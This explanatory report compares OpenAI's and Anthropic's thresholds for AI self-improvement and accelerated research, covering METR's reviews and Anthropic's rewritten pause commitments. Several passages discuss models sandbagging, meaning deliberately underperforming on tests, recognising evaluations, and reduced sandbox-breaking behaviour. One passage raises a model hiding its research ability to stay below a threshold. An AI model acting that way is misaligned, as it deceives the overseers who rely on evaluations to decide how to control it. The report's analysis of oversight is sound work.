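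Anthropic's threshold could rise above OpenAI's, because OpenAI's baseline stays in 2024 while Anthropic's rises if progress speeds up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. If new chips and larger budgets had tripled the 2024 pace for three model generations before AI contributed much to the research, Anthropic's rule would require a further doubling, to six times the 2024 pace. A company progressing at five and a half times the 2024 pace could then be over OpenAI's threshold but below Anthropic's.

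Whether a company has crossed a threshold also depends on how it explains its speed. Anthropic's acceleration threshold requires AI-attributable acceleration, meaning a speed-up caused by AI doing the work. Two companies moving at the same pace could disagree about whether their agents or their new data centres were responsible. Anthropic sets a fairly low standard of proof, since it has to find only that AI plausibly played a substantial role. OpenAI requires the model to cause the improvement but gives no method for separating the model's contribution from that of additional computing power.

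A company might meet a threshold without making faster progress. If AI could do all of Anthropic's research at an acceptable cost but a shortage of chips kept progress at its usual pace, Anthropic would meet the replacement test but not OpenAI's speed test. Whether it met OpenAI's agent test would depend on what "superhuman" meant. Conversely, a system that made existing researchers much faster but still needed them could meet a speed test and fail every test of full automation.

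OpenAI has called for international standards on frontier AI, arguing in September 2026 that they could create shared definitions of high-quality evidence and a common baseline for safeguards, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Shared definitions would help, but companies would also need to measure from the same baseline and use the same multiplier for their thresholds to match.

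*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model can complete, half the time, METR benchmark tasks that take a skilled person two months. This rule would avoid arguments over the 2024 baseline and could take effect before research accelerated. But it would measure performance on benchmark tasks instead of research speed, and Naam's comparison of such tasks with OpenAI's own research shows how much the two can differ. The rule could stop a company whose research had barely accelerated, or fail to stop one whose agents did badly on METR's tasks but were very useful in its own laboratory.

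## How the product goals compare with the thresholds

OpenAI defines its intern and its researcher by the tasks each can do under human supervision. It defines its thresholds by how much a model helps every researcher at the company, whether an agent is superhuman, or how fast the whole laboratory progresses. A system can therefore meet its product goal without reaching the threshold that seems to match it, as OpenAI's own ratings suggest the intern did.

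### The intern and the High level

A model at the High level is worth as much to each researcher as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant. Both this threshold and OpenAI's intern goal leave a person in charge, since assistants and interns take direction. They differ in seniority, because the intern handles well-defined tasks, while a researcher can usually give a mid-career engineer a vague problem and leave the details to them. They differ more in how many researchers the model has to help. OpenAI can truthfully claim to have an intern if the system completes some tasks that would take a person a few days, but a model has to help the whole research staff to reach High, so even brilliant work for a single team would not qualify.

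OpenAI publishes its ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In July 2026, it found that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement, and in August it reached the same conclusion about updated versions of two of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra below High too. The card came out on 3 September, three days before the company announced that it had its intern.

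OpenAI used five tests to rate Astra. The one closest to an intern's job consisted of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05 percent), below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. In the other four, models write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model on one GPU, improve an existing small model within five hours, and solve 72 problems in the style of machine-learning competitions. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up training, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show Astra could design and run pretraining at full scale.

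All five tests score the model on a set task. The High threshold is about the model's effect on researchers, which also depends on how many of them use it and how much of its work they have to check. OpenAI's records of how its staff use agents provide this kind of evidence, but it published them to support the intern claim. It judged the product goal and the threshold on different evidence, so it could meet one but not the other without contradicting itself.

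The rating changed about ten weeks later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High but GPT-6.2 Sol had not. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as calling Astra the first model at that level to be deployed externally by the company, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting the result but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

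OpenAI's survey of its research staff is a rough check on the High rating. If the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team to keep their coding agents, then six people with agents are worth ten without, so the agents add about two thirds of a colleague per person. That is fairly close to one assistant per researcher, even though the agents often needed help. An unreliable assistant can be valuable if it is fast and a researcher can run several at once.

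### Which automated researcher would be Critical

The framework equates the Critical threshold with fully automated AI research, but neither of its two tests for that threshold mentions automation. One requires a superhuman agent and the other a fivefold speed-up. A laboratory that did AI research without people, but at ordinary human quality and speed, would fit the general description and fail both tests.

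Whether OpenAI's planned researcher would reach the Critical threshold therefore depends on how one reads the goal. "Researcher" could mean a system about as capable as a competent staff member, which would not meet the agent test because it is not superhuman. But Heaven described a multi-agent system that would work indefinitely and coherently, and thousands of competent agents might together outperform any human scientist. The framework does not specify whether the test applies to a single agent or the whole group.

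"Under human supervision" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that agents need people to supply ideas and catch mistakes, in which case research is only partly automated and the system is probably below Critical. It could also mean that people only watch and can stop the work, in which case the agents may be doing all of it. Supervision alone does not keep a system below the threshold, because a supervised agent can still be superhuman.

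OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists the company's first goal as building the researcher, working with it on alignment and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". This favours the reading in which people still contribute. However, OpenAI still has to find ways to keep people involved, so it has not established that they will be needed.

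The goal also includes "iterative improvements" to deep learning, with no stated speed. These would meet the speed test if a new generation arrived every four weeks for several months, but not if they continued at today's pace.

OpenAI's statements do not make clear whether its automated researcher would reach the Critical threshold. The company reports strong progress toward the researcher but says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, which its framework defines as Critical. That suggests it sees the researcher as the nearer goal, and possibly one below Critical. However, OpenAI also calls progress toward aligned recursive self-improvement important for its mission, so the researcher may be a step toward Critical.

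### Automating the work and speeding it up

A company can automate a large share of its research without becoming much faster. Suppose a project takes one unit of time when people do everything. Agents then take over a share f of the work and do it s times as fast. The people's part still takes 1 − f, and the agents' part takes f/s, so the project as a whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

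Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code, but writing code is only part of research. If coding were just under a third of the work and agents did over 80 percent of it, f, the share of research work done by agents, would be about 0.26. Even if the agents finished instantly, the other 74 percent of the work would take as long as before, so research would speed up by at most 1/0.74, or 1.35 times.

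If agents take over 80 percent of all research work, the laboratory doubles its speed once they work about 2.7 times as fast as people. Agents that work ten times as fast give a speed-up of 3.6, and agents that work 100 times as fast give 4.8. The speed-up approaches 5 only as the time the agents take approaches zero.

| Share of work automated (f) | Highest possible speed-up | Agent speed needed to double the pace | Agent speed needed for five times the pace |
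|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.35 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 | Only in the limit | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.7 | Only in the limit |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 1 | No limit | 2 | 5 |

Full automation brings no speed-up if the agents are only as fast as people, but a laboratory can run five times as fast while people still do some of the work. For example, if agents did 95 percent of the work at 6.3 times human speed, the 5 percent left to people would take up a quarter of the shortened project. The laboratory could then meet OpenAI's speed test while its researchers were still busy and clearly involved in the work.

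Limited computing power is one reason real research departs from this formula. An experiment takes just as long to run whether a person or an agent designed it, so if waiting for experiments takes up half of a project, f cannot exceed 0.5. OpenAI's speed test also requires completing a whole generation in about four weeks, which a single five-week training run would make impossible unless the company shortened the run or overlapped its generations. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Agents can also ease the shortage, because catching a bug early avoids a wasted run.

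Agents also create work that the formula leaves out. Somebody has to write their instructions, check their results and fix their mistakes. If this took a tenth of the original project time, the laboratory that had doubled its speed would work only 1.67 times as fast as it did without agents. Judgement affects the value of the work as well as its speed, since a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same number of them. If agents acquired such judgement, progress could be faster than the formula predicts.

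Finally, the formula assumes that people and agents take turns. If they worked entirely in parallel, a project would take only as long as the slower part. With 80 percent of the work automated and agents four times as fast, each part would take 20 percent of the original project time, so the laboratory would run five times as fast, compared with 2.5 times if they took turns. The actual speedup is probably between the two, because people often need one result before they can choose the next experiment. Agents can also cut the time researchers spend waiting for each other. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

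These effects work in different directions, so the formula cannot predict when a company will reach five times its 2024 pace. It does show that neither the share of code written by AI nor the number of hours agents run is enough to determine when that will happen. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use.

### When the speed test would fire

The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) argues that the speed test would be triggered far too late, after about three years' worth of progress. This estimate assumes that "several months" means six and that research jumps straight to five times its normal pace and stays there. That gives 30 months' worth of progress, which the post rounds up.

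The assumption of a sudden jump favors OpenAI. If the pace instead rose steadily from one to five times normal over a year, that year would bring three years' worth of progress before the six months began. The post also predicts that research will move on quickly to ten or twenty times the normal pace. Two months each at five, ten and twenty times would bring almost six years' worth. These figures depend on an acceleration that nobody has observed, but they show how much progress could happen while waiting for confirmation.

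The post also dismisses the agent test, because the test applies only once a model does research better than the best people. This goes a little too far, since shortages of computing power might delay a fivefold speedup in research for months after a superhuman agent exists, and OpenAI could halt during that time. But the company would already have the model it was supposed to be careful about building.

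A fivefold acceleration should be detectable, though the post also suggests that it might be lost in measurement uncertainty. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly pretraining becomes more efficient, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If a company compared two independent estimates, each as uncertain as Epoch's, the ratio between them could be off by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. A measured fivefold speed-up would then mean a true one of at least 2.2, but a measured doubling would be compatible with no speed-up. The post praises Anthropic's lower threshold because it would be reached sooner, but with this much uncertainty a doubling is much harder to distinguish from noise.

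The complaint is stronger for the term "generational improvement". The post notes that recent leaps have come from training after pretraining, where measurements are even less precise. OpenAI names no unit for comparing one generation with another. It later proposed perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as a basis for shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower values mean better prediction. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the proposal uses the perplexity of the base model, before any later training. Perplexity could therefore supply a unit for progress in pretraining, but it would largely miss improvements from reinforcement learning.

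The post sets two-month METR tasks as the trigger for its own proposed halt because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. It describes the number as somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive, but argues for making a concrete commitment in advance.

The proposal assumed that task lengths would double every three and a half months, leaving perhaps two years to prepare, but that may be an overestimate. Claude Mythos Preview could already handle METR tasks of about four hours with 80 percent success. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, so reaching that length from four hours would take six and a half doublings, or around 23 months. At the proposed 50 percent success rate, the starting point would be higher and the wait shorter. If the trend held, the rule would apply by about spring 2028,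 close to or before OpenAI's deadline for its automated researcher. It would then constrain the company at roughly the time it reached its product goal, which the speed test may not do.

### The case for a high threshold

A halt would set a company back, so it has good reason to reserve one for a capability that clearly justifies it. If OpenAI had required a halt at the High threshold, it would have had to stop in November 2026, when staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its models. Many would have called that a false alarm. When a rule stops work too early, the company also has a strong reason to rewrite it, and staff are less likely to take the next alarm seriously.

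A low threshold would also cover useful tools. An agent that can find a bug in a training run can also help people find dangerous behaviour in a model. OpenAI's debugging test includes six tasks in which a model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments, without hints about what to look for. If good debugging triggered a halt, safety researchers might not get better tools for this work.

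This is a good argument against halting at High, but a weaker one for leaving such a wide gap between High and Critical. If a laboratory were running at three times its 2024 pace, the speedup would be too large to be a false alarm, yet the laboratory would not have to do anything under the speed test. OpenAI could keep the halt at five times the 2024 pace and require stronger safeguards, or a slower schedule, at two and three times. That would let it respond to early evidence without giving up its tools.

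### Announcing the researcher without a halt

OpenAI could announce its automated researcher in March 2028 without reaching its own threshold. Suppose the system carried out whole projects, did 80 percent of the company's research and worked ten times as fast as people, while staff supplied most of the important ideas. Research would then move about 3.6 times as fast as in 2024. A new generation of models would take five to six weeks instead of 20, which is too slow to meet the speed test. If the system was also no better than a good human scientist, it would not meet the agent test either. OpenAI's rule would therefore allow it to continue development, even though it would have an automated AI researcher by any ordinary standard.

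Even an automated researcher that made the laboratory five times as fast might not trigger a halt on the day it was announced, because the speed has to last for several months. OpenAI could stop earlier if it judged the model capable of sustaining that pace, but it would have to make this judgement while celebrating the result. If OpenAI claimed a system that outperformed its best scientists across all of AI research, the system it described would almost certainly meet the threshold.

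The threshold may also have changed by then. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines both "automated researcher" and "Critical", so it can keep its automated researcher from counting as Critical through those definitions as well as through how it builds the system.

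## Who measures whether a threshold has been crossed

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. The company had chosen the measure, collected the data and made the decision itself. METR examined much of the evidence, but it had no say in the decision, and Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's public report. OpenAI and Google also decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds.

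### Anthropic's measurements up to September 2026

Anthropic's simplest measure is a task in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The score depends only on run time, so nobody has to judge the result. But the task covers one small program, and an agent can make a program run faster without being able to choose a worthwhile experiment. Although Claude's result improved about 17-fold, Anthropic estimated in August that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

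Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 also drew on an internal survey of how staff used Claude. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that people estimate such things badly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR was unpersuaded even though, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shown the reviewers unpublished material: some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration and an internal review of the report.

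The R&D Automation Index was meant to measure research work directly. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1 percent of its AI research in February and 26 percent in August, with people still supervising. If a model overestimates Claude's contribution, the index will be too high, and changing the rating model between two dates could look like a change in the work. The index also does not measure how much faster the research went.

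Anthropic's threshold depends on overall progress. The company tracks this with AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which OpenAI has also adapted. Anthropic fits a line through its models' scores over time and compares the recent slope with an earlier one. In its August risk report, it concluded that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

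METR reviewed this report too, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. That is indeed less than two, but readers of the public version could not tell how close it was. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

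In its 22 September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### What METR found inside the company

METR ran a much larger investigation at Anthropic's invitation between 12 August and 29 October. It examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, given problems the statistics don't capture.

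METR's estimate included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, labeled Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report. Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher, which it attributed to the newer models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

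METR thought that AI had caused most of the acceleration, about 80 percent according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though with high uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.7 times its earlier pace without the other causes. That lower figure would not keep the company below its threshold, because its rule counts the whole speed-up as long as AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it. A rule that counted only AI's share would require a larger total speed-up to reach the same threshold.

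The choice of baseline matters at least as much. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20 percent higher than METR assumed, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic had doubled its pace, though they cast less doubt on whether it had accelerated at all. Even a threefold speedup would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed test.

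Outsiders can't determine whether a threshold has been crossed because they can't see most of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR could disclose what kinds of data it had seen and whether its conclusions depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

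In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's McCandlish also defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, because a public account of how to accelerate AI research could worsen the risk METR was investigating. But the redactions also mean that Anthropic's competitive interests limit how well the public can check whether it follows its own rule. An evaluator could show the full evidence to a government without giving it to competitors, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see it.

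METR does not accept payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. It therefore depends on the companies it assesses for much of what it needs. Its response to the February report shows that it is still willing to challenge Anthropic, but Anthropic could choose not to invite it back.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

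Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale and found that the company had changed its account twice in 15 days. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it disclosed that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven progress.

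The warning concerned future models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic wrote, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold," and said it was still assessing the data. It also said that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control.

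By 10 November, Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company amended the prospectus that day to set a price range for its shares. In the same amendment, Anthropic removed the sentence about current models and announced its decision, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Its policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

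The day before, by contrast, Anthropic had said it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the model's system card, the company estimated that capabilities were improving at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports, however, that the result was two or higher in 32 of the 100 times Anthropic refitted its trend.

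| Published in 2026 | Document | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2; METR calculated 1.97 from the private version |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| By 5 November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's investigation | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) |

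These figures do not show a steady rise, because they come from different models and methods. After August, the dispute was mainly about whether the company was above or below two, and the measurements were too imprecise to settle that.

Zinner argues that the system card and the prospectus can both be right, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future progress. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should already have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold, and notes that METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. He considers it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay below the twofold threshold, but offers no direct evidence. A better objection is that the rate of progress is measured across a series of models, so Anthropic can't learn whether that rate has doubled by examining one of them. Ajeya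 Cotra, who works at METR but based her view on its report and Anthropic's policy, also thought the company had crossed the threshold.

A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report. It used its forecast to declare the threshold met early. A company could also use an optimistic forecast of delays to avoid declaring the threshold met, and outsiders would have no more information with which to check it.

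The share offering may also have influenced the decision. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks it knows about, so a prospectus is a better place than most to look for an admission. But investors may also like to hear that a company's research is getting faster. Meeting the threshold placed relatively little burden on Anthropic, since its policy does not require a halt. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, criticised the company for racing to build AI that can build itself.

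### Why it is hard to credit AI with the speed-up

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without Claude. In a medical trial, researchers deal with this problem by comparing patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. METR tried something similar in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and it randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that the programmers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had made them 20 percent faster.

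Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The gap between what they believed and what METR measured is still relevant, because companies still ask their staff how much AI helps. When METR tried to update its research in 2026, it could not get a usable control group because programmers had become so reliant on AI that they would not work without it (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). METR believed that AI's effect on coding productivity was improving but could not measure it with the old design.

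Even a successful trial of programmers would not show how much AI agents help a whole laboratory. Anthropic could randomly withhold agents from some teams, but those teams would still benefit from the code and findings of colleagues who had them. The company would learn how much agents helped a team, but could easily underestimate their overall benefit.

The alternative is to compare the present with the past, when many other things were also different, most obviously computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but the same may not be true at other companies. In an essay published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power. Exame (2026) reports that he gave automation a smaller role, though he thought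 AI might help discover improvements to pretraining as early as 2027.

Pachocki knows far more about OpenAI's research than outsiders do, and OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the ideas behind recent models when interviewed, which supports him. But OpenAI has an interest in this answer, because its Critical threshold is crossed only if a model caused the acceleration. The difference from Anthropic could be real, but OpenAI has not had a comparable outside investigation of how much its research has accelerated.

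Pachocki's essay also reports perplexity as a logarithmic score that falls as prediction improves. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. He suggested that new capabilities might appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but did not claim to know which ones. A company can use such a score to track its base models consistently, but not to find out why they improved. Others can't repeat the test because OpenAI's code is private, and scores on different text are not comparable.

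Surveys rely on workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the question, because people also use faster tools on less valuable tasks. METR gave reasons to doubt that even these gains were as large as reported.

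The gap was wider at Anthropic. In informal Slack polls, staff said the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which The Indian Express notes was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and a large gain for one person need not speed up the whole company.

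Code output seems more objective. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

Suppose researchers always spend a share c of their time on code, however productive the agents become. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code raises their total output by a factor of 8^c. Output rises 2.8-fold if coding takes half their time, doubles if it takes a third, and rises 1.5-fold if it takes a fifth. The result depends heavily on c, which is hard to measure, and on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of other work by writing more code.

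Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with him. A reader of his note also objected that when code is easier to produce, people can test more product ideas but don't find good ones any more often. In that case, the company would produce much more code but make hardly any more progress. Even if Kwa is right about individual researchers, Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI capabilities, which does not necessarily double when researchers' output does.

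Evidence about progress also arrives late, because months can pass between research and the finished model that benefits from it. One good model isn't enough to establish a new trend. Anthropic first explained Mythos as a one-time jump, and didn't conclude that a lasting change in slope fitted the scores better until the Mythos 5.2 system card.

Anthropic's rule also depends on whether the trend is likely to lead to further acceleration, which is partly an economic question. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a paper that models whether better AI could speed up AI research enough for the feedback to sustain itself. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster. If each improvement takes 10 percent more research than the last, the time between models will shrink. If it takes 30 percent more, the time will grow, even though AI speeds up research by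 the same amount.

A company progressing at twice its old pace could be in either situation. METR saw no evidence of a major shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But METR's view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

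### The companies as their own judges

OpenAI used outside evaluators for several parts of its GPT-5.5 system card. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model for biological risks, while CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular tested it for cyberattack risks. Apollo Research looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Self-improvement was the only category tracked under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that no outside organisation evaluated.

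Critics argue that independent bodies should decide when a company has crossed a threshold, because the company's income depends on continuing. OpenAI's record only partly supports this argument. It voluntarily gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement, but that rating required little beyond security controls. The Critical rating it gave the earlier Astra for cyberattacks had worse consequences for the company, and is better evidence that it can reach an unwelcome conclusion. Neither rating required OpenAI to give up the automated researcher it wants to build.

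Anthropic spreads the decision more widely, but keeps it within its own structure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as possible vetoes on major advances in capability. The trust is to elect most of the board once the company has sold its shares. Mowshowitz thinks the policy still depends mainly on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time and it often requires only a strong argument. He also notes that version 3.0 promised only to work towards regular outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR has since done some of these reviews, but it can't overrule Anthropic's decision.

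Outside testers also depend on the company for evidence about a model's research ability. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. Some of the most relevant results came from Anthropic, which told METR that the model could solve most of the tasks in an internal set, each representing about a month of unpublished academic research. METR had to weigh that claim alongside its own, more limited tests.

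The models may make testing less reliable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model recognised a test of research ability and deliberately did badly, its developer could place it below a threshold. The same ability would be harder to hide in daily work, because researchers would notice their experiments getting done faster, but by then the company would already be using the model to build the next one.

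## How the pause commitments were worded and rewritten

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy made further development depend on adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that condition on 24 February 2026. When it declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, its policy did not require it to stop anything.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Under its if-then commitments, if a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

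Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models several generations away would need. Its pledge was therefore clearest about the models it was about to build. For much more capable models, it had promised to stop unless it met a standard it had not yet written. OpenAI is in the same position with its Critical level.

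Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and kept the main promise, which the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The revision added a threshold for AI research but relaxed some procedures. It extended the testing interval from three months to six; Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late. The company argued that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of improving the tests.

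Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger at that level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards and first had to meet it.

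Anthropic's May 2025 policy still required specified safeguards to be in place before the company could "deploy or store" a model that had crossed a threshold, so the rule covered even keeping the model on its servers. A separate procedure applied if the safeguards were not ready.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made these commitments, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

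### What version 3.0 put in their place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer commits the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers do. For each threshold, it lists plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its rivals, and recommendations that Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk low if the whole industry followed them. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally."

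In version 3.0, the measures Anthropic sets for itself can fall well short of those it recommends for the industry. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the models. Mowshowitz points out that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is presumably not doing enough by its own standard.

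Anthropic replaced the old pledge with two new duties. One is to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to lower them simply because it is failing to meet them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was only moderately confident that its internal attacks on its chemical and biological weapons safeguards would match its bug bounty programme by January 2027, but it reached that goal in October 2026. So Anthropic does pursue goals that nobody can force it to meet, but this one helped it release models safely and did not require it to hold any back.

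The other new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, including every model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must publish a discussion of the risk within 30 days of recognising it. Each report must explain whether the benefits of continuing justify the risks.

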